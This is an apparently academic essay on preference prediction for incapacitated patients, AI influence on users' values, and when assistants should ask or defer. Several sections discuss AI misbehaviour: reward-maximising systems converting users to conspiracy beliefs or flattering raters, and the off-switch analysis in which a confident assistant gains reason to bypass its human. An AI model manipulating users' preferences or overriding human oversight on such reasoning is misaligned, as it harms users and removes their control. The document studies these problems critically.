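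Ellis and Huang also looked at cases where a person's instructions and past choices pointed to different lotteries. An agent using Anthropic's Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time, and one using GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. If instructions are only evidence of what someone will choose, an agent should give them whatever weight makes its forecasts most accurate. But Ana might tell her assistant to turn down extra night shifts because she knows she tends to accept them. The assistant should follow her instruction even though it would be a poor forecast of what she would do.

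### Deciding for someone who can't

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, describe a 26-year-old woman, S, whose brain went without oxygen when her heart stopped. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on a feeding tube. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

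Doctors and families in many countries approach such cases through substituted judgement. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* explains that this has two parts: the question of what the patient would decide in her present circumstances if she were able to, and the moral claim that others should decide the same way. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, set out when this standard applies. A patient who can decide does so herself. If she can't, her surrogate (the person who decides for her, usually a relative) should follow any wishes she expressed earlier about the treatment. If she left none, the surrogate should use substituted judgement. If nobody knows anything about her values either, the surrogate should choose what would benefit her most.

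Funer and Hempeler report that a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to decide when an important decision comes up. Surrogates find deciding for these patients distressing, and in studies with imaginary cases they misjudge what their relative would want about a third of the time.

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor. Researchers would survey many people about the treatment they would want in various situations, and measure how their answers vary with characteristics such as age, religion and education. A computer could then estimate what a patient with S's characteristics would probably want. Rid and Wendler considered using the estimate as an aid to discussion, as a default that a surrogate could reject, or as a stronger default that only compelling evidence about the patient's values could override.

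Critics objected that S might not want what most young women of her background want, and that a decision made for her should rest on her own values. Earp and colleagues therefore proposed a personalised predictor, a language model further trained on material by or about the patient, such as her emails, medical records and answers to questionnaires. It is also meant to predict how she would want others to decide for her, including how much say she would give her family.

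In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke and colleagues (2025) built the first working prototype of a predictor, though not from a language model. They used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One version used only demographic facts, another used information that hospitals would probably have, and a third used more about the person's own preferences. The best average accuracy was 70.6%, and all three versions predicted the participants' choices better than their partners did.

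Predicting more accurately than the partners is an achievement, but the test covered only one yes-or-no question. How impressive 70.6% accuracy is also depends on how evenly people's answers were split. If 65% wanted resuscitation, predicting yes for everyone would be right 65% of the time.

Language models have predicted treatment choices with similar accuracy. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng reports 70.5% accuracy for GPT-4, a 2023 model. But in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues describe earlier results of about 70% as predictions of average choices, and say it is unclear whether such models can predict the choices of individuals who differ from the average.

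Earp and colleagues suggest that a medical version of Park's interviews might do better, and that if it achieved something like 85% accuracy, it would be much better than most human surrogates. But the 85% is normalised (divided by the rate at which people repeat their own answers), while the surrogates' accuracy of about two-thirds is not. If patients repeat their own answers 80% of the time, a husband who is right 68% of the time also has a normalised accuracy of 85%. Interview-based models may turn out to predict patients' choices better than their families do, but these figures don't show that they would.

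### Is getting the right answer enough?

Annoni (2024) argues in *It is not about autonomy* that even if a predictor were always right about what a patient would have chosen, following it wouldn't respect her autonomy, because respecting autonomy takes more than delivering the right treatment. Otherwise, a doctor who correctly guessed that a conscious patient would be happy to receive a placebo could respect her autonomy by giving her one in secret. Annoni thinks the case for predictors should rest on other benefits, such as honouring the patient's identity or making things easier for her family.

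Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) reply in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons* that the secret placebo is wrong because it bypasses a choice the patient can make. S can't make one, so her relatives respect the autonomy she used to have by following the values she held then. Doctors already treat unconscious people in emergencies without explicit consent, and few people think this violates their autonomy. Annoni answered that the patient must have expressed the preference through a specific act of self-determination (quoted in Marchegiani, 2026, *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*).

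Enoch's distinction between sovereignty and non-alienation does much to settle this dispute. A predictor can't give the patient a say in her treatment, so Annoni is right that it can't serve her sovereignty. It can still serve her non-alienation by helping her family treat her in line with her deep commitments, and she has an interest in that even if she decides nothing.

If that is the purpose, though, a predictor should look for the treatment that fits a patient's values rather than the one she would choose. Earp and colleagues accept this in their 2026 paper, even for a patient whose terror of needles would have made her refuse the treatment. Yet researchers test predictors by counting how often they match people's choices. A predictor that forecast the refusal would count as accurate, although by Earp and colleagues' standard it would have given the wrong advice. And if the patient never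 recovers, nobody can ask her whether the advice was right.

Starke and Jox (2024) argue in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots* that respecting someone's autonomy also requires understanding her reasons, and that only another autonomous person can fully do this. They point out that language models sometimes give opposite answers when a question is reworded, and that nobody would rely on a human surrogate who did that. This is a good reason to test a predictor with many wordings. But the experiments on constructed preferences found that ordinary people's answers often depend on wording too, so that dependence can't be a reason to ignore everyone who shows it.

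The demand for reasons also seems too strong. In an example from Earp and colleagues, a family knows that Grandpa would refuse treatment if he were in a coma with little chance of recovery, but they don't know why. They can still act on what he wanted. His reasons would matter more if he had never considered such a situation, because the family would then have to work out how his views applied to it.

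Starke and Jox's most practical worry is that surrogates won't feel able to overrule a predictor with a better record than theirs, so its predictions will in practice settle the decision. Earp and colleagues want families to be free to ignore the predictor, and propose small trials to see whether they feel pressure to follow it. Starke and Jox had also called for tests of whether predictors work at all, and Starke went on to lead the Swiss study.

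### Written wishes and predicted ones

An advance directive is a document in which someone says what treatment she would want if she became unable to decide. Funer and Hempeler argue that following a directive respects a patient's autonomy better than following even a very accurate prediction. One reason is that a directive is direct evidence of a preference she formed, though a perfect predictor would remove that advantage. Their other reason, which they take from the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, would still apply. The patient makes a decision about her future care by writing a directive, so it is "performative, not merely evidentiary".

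Suppose S had written that she didn't want tube feeding in this condition, and a model predicted with certainty that she would accept it if she could think about her situation now. If her directive were only evidence of her preferences, the prediction would replace it as better evidence. But if writing it was a decision, her family would need a reason to set it aside, such as a sign that she had withdrawn it or hadn't imagined a case like this one. The prediction might lead them to look for such a reason, but it wouldn't cancel her decision.

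According to *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* (2020), people often change their minds about life-sustaining treatment, and more often when they haven't put their wishes in a directive. Writing a directive may help settle a person's preference, as a constitutive view would suggest. But people who already have firm views may also be more likely to write one, as we would expect on the evidential view.

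Few people complete advance directives, and those who do often write something too vague to help. Earp and colleagues cite a review that found no evidence that planning ahead in this way makes patients more likely to get the care they want. They also mention other bioethicists' suggestion that a predictor could draft a directive for the person to correct and approve while she was still able to. Her approval would make the forecast her own decision, provided she read the draft carefully.

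Marchegiani thinks personalised predictors are the wrong tool even when there is no directive. If a patient's messages show what she would want, her family can read them and don't need a prediction. If they don't, the model will fill the gap with what it learned from other people, and its answer may sound just as personal. Marchegiani imagines a patient, Alice, who told her family for years that withdrawing life support was a sin but recently confided to a friend that she was having doubts. A model trained on all her messages would probably repeat the view she expressed most often. Marchegiani would instead have a computer search the messages and show the family what Alice said on each side, when, and to whom.

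This is a good way to handle Alice's messages, but Marchegiani's dilemma leaves out a possibility. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, people had not said beforehand which of the new lotteries they would take, but their earlier choices together improved the forecast. S's past decisions about her health might similarly point one way even if she never mentioned feeding tubes. Marchegiani could rightly reply that the model has to learn from other people how such decisions tend to go together, but S's husband also relies on his experience of other people when he tries to work out what she would want.

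Marchegiani makes a stronger case about checking the result. S's parents couldn't tell from a fluent answer alone how much of it came from S and how much from strangers. A search would give them messages they could judge for themselves, though S and her friends would lose some privacy. Her parents would still have to decide how much weight to give each message.

### When the person can answer

*What you believe you want, may not be what the algorithm knows* (2023) asks whether preference predictors could eventually lead doctors to overrule patients who are able to decide, though it doesn't recommend this. The case for using predictors with patients like S doesn't support overruling patients who can decide. The alternative to a prediction for S is a relative's guess or a judgement about her interests, so even a small gain in accuracy is a reason to use the predictor. Ana can make her own decision,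 and the assistant would not be entitled to replace it even if it guessed her choices better than her mother could. Earp and colleagues agree that a competent person's decision should normally settle the matter, and say that predictors should not override people who can still choose.

Some of the same researchers now propose a different use for people who can choose. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a "patient co-pilot" that learns a person's priorities from imaginary cases, suggests a treatment, and shows which of her values led to the suggestion and where they conflict. An early prototype agreed with participants 86.7% of the time. If people see a suggestion before they choose, some of the agreement may come from their going along with it. Since the tool is supposed to help people think, a more useful test would be whether they understood their options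 better and stood by their decisions later.

The case for relying on a prediction depends on whether anyone can ask the patient in time, not on how ill the patient is. A man who is delirious after an accident may need a blood transfusion tonight and a knee operation within the next month. If he has left no instructions about the transfusion, his doctors may have nothing better than a good prediction of what he would want. But they should postpone the knee operation until he can tell them what he wants, even if the predictor is just as accurate about that choice.

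## What should an AI aim at when its help changes what people want?

An assistant that someone uses every day can change that person's values. A predictor for an unconscious patient can't, though it may be wrong about what her values are. Suppose Ben lets an AI arrange his dinners. He currently values home cooking at 8 out of 10 and takeaway at 5. Under policy A, the AI serves home cooking and doesn't change his tastes. Under policy B, it serves takeaway until he values takeaway at 9.

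| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| By Ben's present values | 8 | 5 |
| By the values each policy leaves him with | 8 | 9 |

Telling the assistant to satisfy Ben's preferences doesn't settle which policy it should follow, because the policy affects what his preferences will be. Even if a perfect preference model supplied all four numbers, the assistant would still need a rule for choosing a row. The woman deciding whether to have a child faced a similar conflict between present and later ratings. Ben's case is also dangerous because a system rewarded according to his ratings can increase its reward by changing him.

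### When the reward function changes

Most methods of training AI systems assume that a person has one fixed reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, dropped this assumption. In their models a person has a cognitive state, θ, which includes whatever affects her evaluations, such as tastes, beliefs and moods. Each θ comes with its own reward function, Rθ, and the AI's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. The total reward for a series of actions is then

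Rθ(action 1) + Rθ(action 2) + … + Rθ(action n)

and somebody has to decide which θ belongs in each term. The decision doesn't matter if one policy is best according to every θ the person could reach. Otherwise, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous.

They compare eight objectives. These four show the main difficulties:

| Whose preferences count | What the assistant does for Ben | Main flaw |
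|---|---|---|
| Ben's at the start | Serves home cooking | Can block changes he would welcome |
| Ben's at each dinner | Serves takeaway if it plans far enough ahead | Rewards changing him if this pays off in time |
| Ben's at the end | Serves takeaway | Ignores what he wanted before |
| All the Bens he could become, jointly | Depends on what he would eat without it | Often permits only inaction |

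Suppose the assistant scores each dinner by Ben's preferences at the time, and his rating of takeaway rises by one point a week from 5 to 9. Both policies have earned 80 points after ten weeks, and takeaway is ahead from the eleventh. Carroll and colleagues give a harsher example. Bob hates conspiracy theories, so the system loses 100 points for showing him one, but doing so makes him a believer who awards 100 points for each one after that. A system that plans three or more steps ahead does best by converting him. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time have an objective close to this one.

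Planning less far ahead would remove some of these incentives, but it would also make the system ignore the long-term harms of its influence. For example, a system that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait because it gets clicks immediately, even though it later loses the user's trust.

Counting only Ben's final preferences gives the assistant even more freedom to change him. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback, in which people judge answers after reading them. A chatbot can then get better ratings by flattering or misleading those people.

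Holding the assistant to a user's initial preferences can still cause harm, even though it looks safer. If the user already believes in conspiracy theories, the assistant will keep supplying them and pull him back if he begins to doubt. This objective also doesn't guarantee that the assistant will leave people's preferences alone. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An assistant that serves his initial ambition will urge him to become a poet and keep him at it after he has come to loathe it.

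The joint objective requires a policy to be at least as good as the AI doing nothing, according to every self the person could become. Suppose the Ben who loves takeaway would rate home cooking at 6. If Ben would eat toast without the assistant, and both Bens rate toast at 4, then both policies pass and the rule doesn't rank them. If he would cook the same meals without the assistant, takeaway fails because his present self would lose 3 points. In Bob's case only inaction passes. That suits Bob, but a therapy chatbot under this rule couldn't do anything that the client's present self would count as a loss, even if he would later be grateful for it.

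Carroll and colleagues argue that treating Ben as having a single stable preference, for whichever dinner he likes at the time, just brings back the objective of counting his preferences at each dinner. It also leaves out what he now thinks of a future in which someone has manipulated him and he is happy about it.

Carroll and colleagues also give an example in which influence seems welcome. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes nudges when she is tired but wants them once she has energy. Her reward functions have the same numbers as Bob's, so if the AI should nudge Diana but leave Bob alone, no rule that uses only those numbers can be right about both. The cases differ in other ways. Conspiracy theories tend to be false, for instance, and Diana may have signed up for the trainer. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description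 could separate the cases, but they doubt that designers could collect every relevant fact for a general-purpose system.

### How much do assistants change people?

Later research suggests that the problem is real, though its size is uncertain. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. A chatbot then tried to persuade them to raise ratings below 5 and lower ratings above 5. On average, the low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and were at 4.7 two weeks later, while the high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and then 7.0. Ratings barely changed when people talked to a neutral chatbot, which they found just as convincing.

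The chatbot was pushing people towards more moderate ratings, but extreme ratings often drift that way anyway when people give them a second time. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation. However, they had instructed the chatbot to persuade people, so the experiment shows what an assistant could do to someone's values, not what ordinary assistants usually do.

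*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, looking for ones that could distort users' beliefs or value judgements, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. However, in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of approving ratings than average. Some users who had sent messages that the AI drafted later regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me", and ratings given at the time would miss that regret. Sharma and colleagues add that the high ratings might also reflect a real wish to defer to the AI, in which case approval would be better evidence of what users want.

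### Norms for a good assistant

Perhaps preferences are the wrong target. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject four assumptions that they call preferentist:

- People act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences, which a utility function can represent.
- To be rational is to maximise expected utility.
- An AI is aligned with one person if it satisfies her preferences as far as possible.
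- An AI is aligned with many people if it does the same for their combined preferences.

Their main objection is that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from values and reasons, sometimes incompletely. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) also questions whether a machine that matches people's preferences thereby matches their values.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an AI could sometimes aim at what a person would prefer if she were better informed. But if Ben's tastes merely drift, his new preference is no better informed than his old one, so this method gives the assistant no reason to favour either.

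Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI should instead follow norms that suit its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should help agree on those norms. For a general assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant. It admits what it doesn't know about a person's preferences and doesn't pretend that a hard choice has an obvious answer. It lets the person's values grow without manipulating them, and it won't harm other people for her. They think developers already do something like this, because the people who rate chatbot answers usually judge them by criteria such as helpfulness and truthfulness, not by what they personally want.

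Roles explain some of our judgements about influence. A waiter who tried to reform Ben's diet would be overstepping, but a dietitian Ben had hired to do that would not. The proposal helps less with a general-purpose assistant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that such an assistant should allow "normatively acceptable" ways for values to change, but we still need to know which ways are acceptable.

### Setting limits on influence

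Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the idea that AI systems can't avoid influencing preferences, so designers should govern the influence. They describe preferences as having layers: immediate wants, practical goals, long-term commitments that form part of a person's identity, and abstract values. All of these can change through interaction, including through a person's own choices. The system tries to improve the person's well-being over time, but only within five constraints:

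1. It should not create too much conflict between the layers.
2. The person should be able to endorse the result when she looks back.
3. It should not move her preferences too far.
4. It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate where they shape her preferences.
5. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The second constraint uses the preferences the person ends up with, so policy B could pass it if Ben is pleased by then. The first has a loophole too. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant finds she is more satisfied if it soothes her worries about health. Soothing them would also reduce the conflict between her cravings and her values, because she would care less about her health. The fourth constraint would stop the assistant from telling her that fast food is harmless, but not from encouraging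 her to live for the moment.

Much therefore depends on the limit on influence. In simplified form, it requires that at every time t

distance(θₜ under the policy, θₜ under a baseline) ≤ δ

where the baseline is some other course that the person's preferences might have taken, often the one without the AI. A further limit applies to the sum of these distances over time. Kanwal and Tran present δ as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula limits how far Ben has moved by any date, whether it took him a week or ten years.

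Suppose we measure the distance only by Ben's rating of takeaway, which would stay at 5 without the assistant. If δ is 2, the assistant can raise the rating only to 7, and home cooking is then better by both his present and his later values. If δ is 4, policy B is allowed again. If new colleagues would have raised his rating to 8 anyway, the assistant adds only one point by raising it to 9, which is allowed even when δ is 2.

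Kanwal and Tran leave δ and the baseline open, and say that choosing them involves value judgements. They also recognise that a baseline without the AI is unsuitable for someone whose addiction would get worse without it. They suggest that the right comparison for a pupil might be with a human tutor.

### Who decides which changes are good?

Researchers often penalize AI assistants for trying to change a user's values. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well assistants support human agency, deducts five points if an assistant pressures a user to abandon a stated value, and three if it uses subtler tactics to steer the user away from it, such as unsolicited counterarguments. Yet many people would want a good friend to offer such a counterargument.

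Public agreement, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour, seems a better way to set some of these standards. The public could reasonably ban a delivery company's assistant from disguising adverts as advice, but it has much less right to decide how much Ben may come to like takeaway.

That seems to be up to Ben, which suggests a defence of preference-based alignment. Franklin and colleagues point out that people have preferences about which preferences to have and how they change. Ben might want to enjoy vegetables more, and be glad to get there by trying recipes but not through adverts he doesn't notice. A model could learn this from what he says and from which past changes he welcomed or resented. Suppose being steered into loving takeaway bothers him enough to take 5 points off the value of policy B. If it would still bother him afterwards, policy B is worth only 9 − 5 = 4 by his later values,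 and policy A is better by both his earlier and his later values. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their models can express such preferences only indirectly, and suggest letting reward functions evaluate changes from one reward function to another.

But policy B might also change what Ben thinks about being steered. If he ends up grateful for it, takeaway is worth 9 again. The assistant could prioritize the views he held before it began to influence him, but some people start out with views that would keep them from ever learning anything. Franklin and colleagues also warn against letting a weak preference about one's preferences automatically override a strong ordinary one, so someone still has to decide how much weight to give each.

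The defence still applies in many cases. Ben may object to being lied to, and still object after his tastes change. Where his earlier and later views agree like this, the assistant can aim at something its own influence doesn't change. But he may never have thought about whether he wants to become someone who loves takeaway. A model would then have no settled view to learn, and the way the assistant raised the question could affect his answer.

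## Which decisions can a person hand to an AI without loss?

Even an assistant with sensible aims has to know when to act alone and when to ask. Ana lets hers reorder soap and would be annoyed if it asked each time, but she would be far more annoyed if it accepted a job on her behalf without asking. Computer scientists usually explain the difference by how sure the assistant is about what she wants.

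### What a question is worth

A standard model of AI assistance is the assistance game. *AssistanceZero* (2025) defines it as a game in which a person and an assistant act to maximise the same reward function, but the assistant can't observe the part that specifies the person's goal. It has to infer the goal from what the person does, and in that study's environment there were about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The model formalises the view that choices are evidence of preferences, since it assumes, as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) states, that the human knows the objective and the robot at first does not.

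Suppose a right guess is worth 10 to Ana, a wrong guess is worth 0, and answering a question costs her 1. If the assistant is 80% sure what she wants, acting on its guess is worth 8 on average. Asking is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so it gains 1. If the assistant is 95% sure, its guess is worth 9.5 and asking loses 0.5. In general, it should ask when

(chance of a wrong guess) × (loss from a wrong guess) > cost of asking

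In this example, the assistant should ask until it is 90% sure if a mistake would lose 10, and until it is 99% sure if a mistake would lose 100. This difference already explains why it should ask about jobs more readily than about soap.

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built a system that works this way. It lists what a user might mean, simulates her answers to a possible question, and asks only if the expected improvement is large enough to justify asking. They tested it on simulated cooking tasks with simulated users, who had hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk. When given examples of other users' preferences to learn from, the system satisfied 56% to 59% of the hidden preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Even a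 system that always asked did about six percentage points worse.

If Ana loses only 1 by undoing a wrong guess, acting at 80% confidence is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 9 = 9.8, which is better than asking. So if she can easily cancel, an assistant might reasonably book a restaurant without asking her first. The case for accepting a job without asking is weaker, because she would lose much more by withdrawing.

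### When the assistant has nothing left to learn

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses similar reasoning to analyze when a robot would let a person stop it. The robot can act at once, propose the action and wait for her response, or switch itself off. Its objective is to do what is best for her, but it may be uncertain what that is.

Suppose accepting the research post would be worth either 10 or −10 to Ana, and the assistant assigns some probability to 10. The assistant can accept at once or first give her the chance to stop it. The table shows what the assistant expects her to gain if it waits, ignoring the time this takes her.

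| Assistant's confidence | Gain if Ana always judges correctly | Gain if she judges correctly 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 1.5 |
| 95% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 100% | 0 | −0.5 |

In this example, waiting for Ana helps only while her reliability exceeds the assistant's confidence. Once the assistant is certain, her occasional mistakes give it a reason to bypass her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that deferring is sometimes wrong. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for instance, shouldn't give the child an off switch. But the result is more troubling when the person is an adult. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also proves that if a person is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it remains uncertain.

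An assistant that knew exactly what Ana wanted might still lack facts that she has. If the institute's director had told her by phone that the funding was in doubt, the assistant would have a reason to check with her, but only until it learned about the call.

If Ana's answers are only evidence, then, the reason to ask shrinks as the model improves. Constitutive views add a reason that doesn't. Let d again be what Ana gains from deciding for herself. With the earlier numbers, leaving the decision to her gains

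10 × (chance of a wrong guess) − 1 + d

If d is 3, the gain is still 2 when the assistant can't be wrong. On Chang's view, d could include a reason that Ana creates by committing to one post. It could also include the value she places on having chosen, which the evidential view allows for too. For soap, d is probably close to 0, so she loses almost nothing by handing the decision over.

The sum also leaves out authority. If the assistant had a perfect model of Ana's preferences, it wouldn't need to ask her "Which post do you prefer?", because that question only asks for evidence. But "Shall I accept?" asks for permission, which the assistant can't get from a forecast.

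### Returning hard choices to people

Chang proposes in *Human in the Loop!* that machines should recognise when options are on a par and return the choice to a person. She doesn't object to machines making choices for people, and thinks it is too late to prohibit this, since algorithms already select the news people read and help decide who gets a mortgage. But she argues that if machines are to share human values, they should face hard choices as humans do. In an assistance game, a machine consults a person because it lacks information, whereas under Chang's proposal it would consult the person even if it had all the relevant information.

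According to Chang, when a choice involves uncertainty, incomparability or vagueness, nothing about the options themselves makes it wrong for a machine to toss a coin. When the options are on a par, she thinks they never make tossing a coin permissible. In a February 2025 talk, reported in Michael Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, she explained that people respond to hard choices by committing or drifting, and that what they do shapes the values they have afterwards. A machine may predict how a person would commit, but if the person never does, the machine's values and the person's will diverge.

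Suppose the assistant predicts that Ana would commit to research if asked. Without asking, it accepts the research post for her and gives science more weight in everything it does for her. The following spring, it books her into a conference on her mother's birthday because the added weight makes the choice look easy. But Ana never made the commitment, and she would have found that choice hard.

This is a good reason not to record commitments that people haven't made, but a weaker reason to ask Ana about the job. The assistant could accept the job for her, leave her weights unchanged and continue to treat such choices as hard. Chang allows people to drift, and Ana could drift by letting the assistant pick.

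In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang*, a 2026 interview, Chang compares handing decisions to an AI to letting well-meaning parents choose their child's career, spouse and city. Each choice might be reasonable, but a child who always went along with them would become the person her parents wanted. The comparison is persuasive about a lifetime of large decisions, but it doesn't show that much is lost when an assistant settles one of them.

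### Can a machine tell that a choice is hard?

Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that current AI agents can't recognise hard choices because they are designed to optimise. Wang calls this the Identification Problem. One common method gives each objective a weight and adds up the weighted scores, as we did for Ana's jobs. Either one option gets a higher total or they tie, whatever the weights.

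Another method lists every option that no alternative matches or beats in every respect. Both of Ana's jobs would be on the list, but being listed doesn't show that the choice between them is hard. If the hospital cut the pay to a tenth, Ana would turn the job down at once, yet it would stay on the list because it is nearer her parents. Looking for choices where a system is split 50–50 doesn't work either, because the system may lack information or the options may be equally good.

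Language models can explain at length why a choice is hard, but Wang argues that they are predicting what a decision-maker would say, not weighing options themselves. Wang also doubts that they could learn from behaviour which choices people find hard. Someone who goes to Lisbon instead of Barcelona may have preferred Lisbon all along, picked it arbitrarily or come to prefer it by deliberating, and the trip alone doesn't show which.

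The first objection matters little to Ana. If the assistant hands the right choices back to her, it doesn't need to find them hard itself. The second is more serious, but a good preference model could use more than her past choices. It could predict whether she would still be torn if the institute offered another £500 a year, which is Chang's small-improvement test. It would also have to predict whether more information would let her decide, since she might be torn only because she knows too little.

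Wang suggests, but does not test, a remedy. An agent could contain several scoring models with slightly different but acceptable weights, and act only when they agree. With Ana's earlier scores, models that gave science a weight of 0.4 or 0.5 would score the hospital higher, and models that gave it 0.6 or 0.7 would score the research post higher, so the agent would treat the choice as hard. A small pay rise wouldn't change this, but adding 2 to the research post's score would put it ahead in every model. The method would work equally well if the comparison were vague and the posts were not on a par, so engineers could use it before philosophers agree about parity. But the engineers would still need to know which weights are acceptable to Ana.

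Even an agent that recognised a hard choice would face what Wang calls the Resolution Problem. Wang defines resolving such a choice as forming a preference where there was none, by deliberating and without learning new facts. People do this by reconsidering their aims. Wang argues that AI agents lack the autonomy to change their objectives in this way, because even systems that modify their own rewards do so under rules that people designed. More autonomy might let them resolve hard choices, but it could also make their aims drift from ours and become harder to trace.

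This problem matters less for Ana than it seems. If her assistant changed its own objectives until it preferred the research post, it would resolve its own hard choice but leave her as undecided as before. The problem matters more when returning the choice to a person is impractical. A self-driving car may face many hard choices about how to distribute risk, and Wang points out that handing them all to the driver would be dangerous and defeat the purpose of the car.

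### How often would Ana have to answer?

The number of choices an assistant returned would depend on the range of weights it treated as acceptable. Every choice between science and closeness has a tipping point, the weight at which the two options score the same. For Ana's jobs it is about 0.55. Suppose the assistant makes 50 such choices a day, with tipping points spread evenly between 0 and 1. With a range of 0.4 to 0.7, it would return to her the 15 choices whose tipping points fall within it. With a range of 0.5 to 0.6, it would return 5.

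Most of these would be trivial, such as whether to take the earlier train home or stay for a seminar. Wang thinks picking arbitrarily is fine when little is at stake, and an assistant that followed this advice would need to judge both how important and how hard a choice is. Ana's answers could also reduce the number of questions. If she settled on a weight close to 0.6, the range might narrow to between 0.58 and 0.62, and the assistant would return only two choices a day to her.

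Existing AI assistants do not consistently leave even large decisions to their users. *HumanAgencyBench* tested 25 models with 500 simulated requests to make an important life decision. The users said they would act on the reply and gave a reason, such as stress, why the model should decide. One situation used to generate the requests was a choice between two job offers. Another model graded the replies, and the average score for leaving the decision to the user was 39.2%. Averages by developer were 59.5% for Anthropic, 42.5% for Google, 30.3% for Meta, 26.1% for OpenAI and 17.8% for xAI.

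A typical reply expressed hesitation but still recommended a course of action. This can be reasonable, since a friend might do the same and the user can still disagree. It is more worrying when the user has said she will do whatever the reply recommends. The benchmark also included only one reply per request, so it couldn't show whether a longer conversation would have helped her decide.

All 25 models date from 2025 or earlier, and their behavior was already changing. On a separate test of asking clarifying questions, the average score was 24.2%, but four of the newest models scored between 62% and 81%. However, when Nguyen-Hien and colleagues increased the reasoning effort of newer models in 2026, the models generally asked for clarification less often. The researchers suggest that the extra reasoning went into composing an answer, with little devoted to deciding whether to ask.

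### Choosing not to choose

Ana may not want the assistant to return every hard choice to her. In *Requiring Active Choosing Is A Form of Paternalism*, Sunstein (2014) observes that people sometimes choose not to choose because they have limited attention, lack information or worry about their own biases. Many would rather leave decisions about health or retirement plans to an institution they trust. Sunstein argues that anyone who overrides this wish and insists on a choice is probably being paternalistic. An assistant that kept returning choices to Ana after she had told it to stop could be criticized for the same reason.

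According to Sunstein, whether people should choose or delegate depends largely on how burdensome deciding is and how much harm errors would do. By this test, people should almost always delegate to an assistant that makes no errors, for the same reason that assistance games eventually stop recommending questions. The test leaves out what Ana gains by deciding for herself. But delegating is also a decision, and how much of that gain she keeps depends on how she delegates.

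If a doctor tells her AI assistant to turn down extra night shifts, she has made one decision that covers many cases. Each refusal is still her decision, at least in the cases she had in mind. Suppose her hospital then needs more doctors after a train crash. Her instruction literally covers this shift, but she probably wasn't thinking of emergencies when she gave it, so the assistant should ask her.

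If Ana has a veto, the assistant acts unless she stops it. This suits decisions that are easy to reverse, as long as she notices them in time. Her silence is poor evidence that she agreed, because she may have been busy. If the assistant needs her approval each time, silence no longer counts as agreement, but she has to answer far more often.

People do seem to want such mixed arrangements. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI. Each considered nine of 45 tasks, ranging from finding recipes to suggesting a diagnosis, and said how much an AI should do if it could do the whole task:

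| How much the AI should do | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| None | 16.0% |
| A little | 17.7% |
| A moderate amount | 25.6% |
| A lot | 25.8% |
| The entire amount | 15.0% |

People wanted the most automation for travel and communication, and the least for mental health and emotional support. Those who worried that automation would make life less exciting or fulfilling wanted less of it, as we would expect if doing a task is valuable in itself. But the association was small. Each extra point of worry went with a drop of 0.08 in desired automation, on a scale from 0 to 4, while each extra point of trust in the AI went with a rise of 0.47. How much a task mattered to someone's long-term well-being or identity made no detectable difference once the researchers controlled for other factors.

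Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want an AI to do much of the work while they keep the final say. One participant wanted it to act "autonomously" but also wanted "to approve and review major changes". Only 8.8% of the written answers explicitly asked for review, approval or final authority. The share of people who want this control could be higher, since the question was about how the AI should do the task and many people may have taken their final say for granted. The tasks were also hypothetical, so the survey can't show how carefully people would use the control they asked for.

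Approval can easily become routine. Suppose Ana's assistant sends her 40 requests a day, and one in 200 is a mistake. She would see a mistake about once every five days, and she might well stop reading. If she approves everything, the assistant learns nothing from her approval. In the off-switch game, an AI that waits for someone who responds the same way to every proposal does no better than if it chose without that person. Ana's approval may still authorise a purchase, but she has not judged whether it was worth making.

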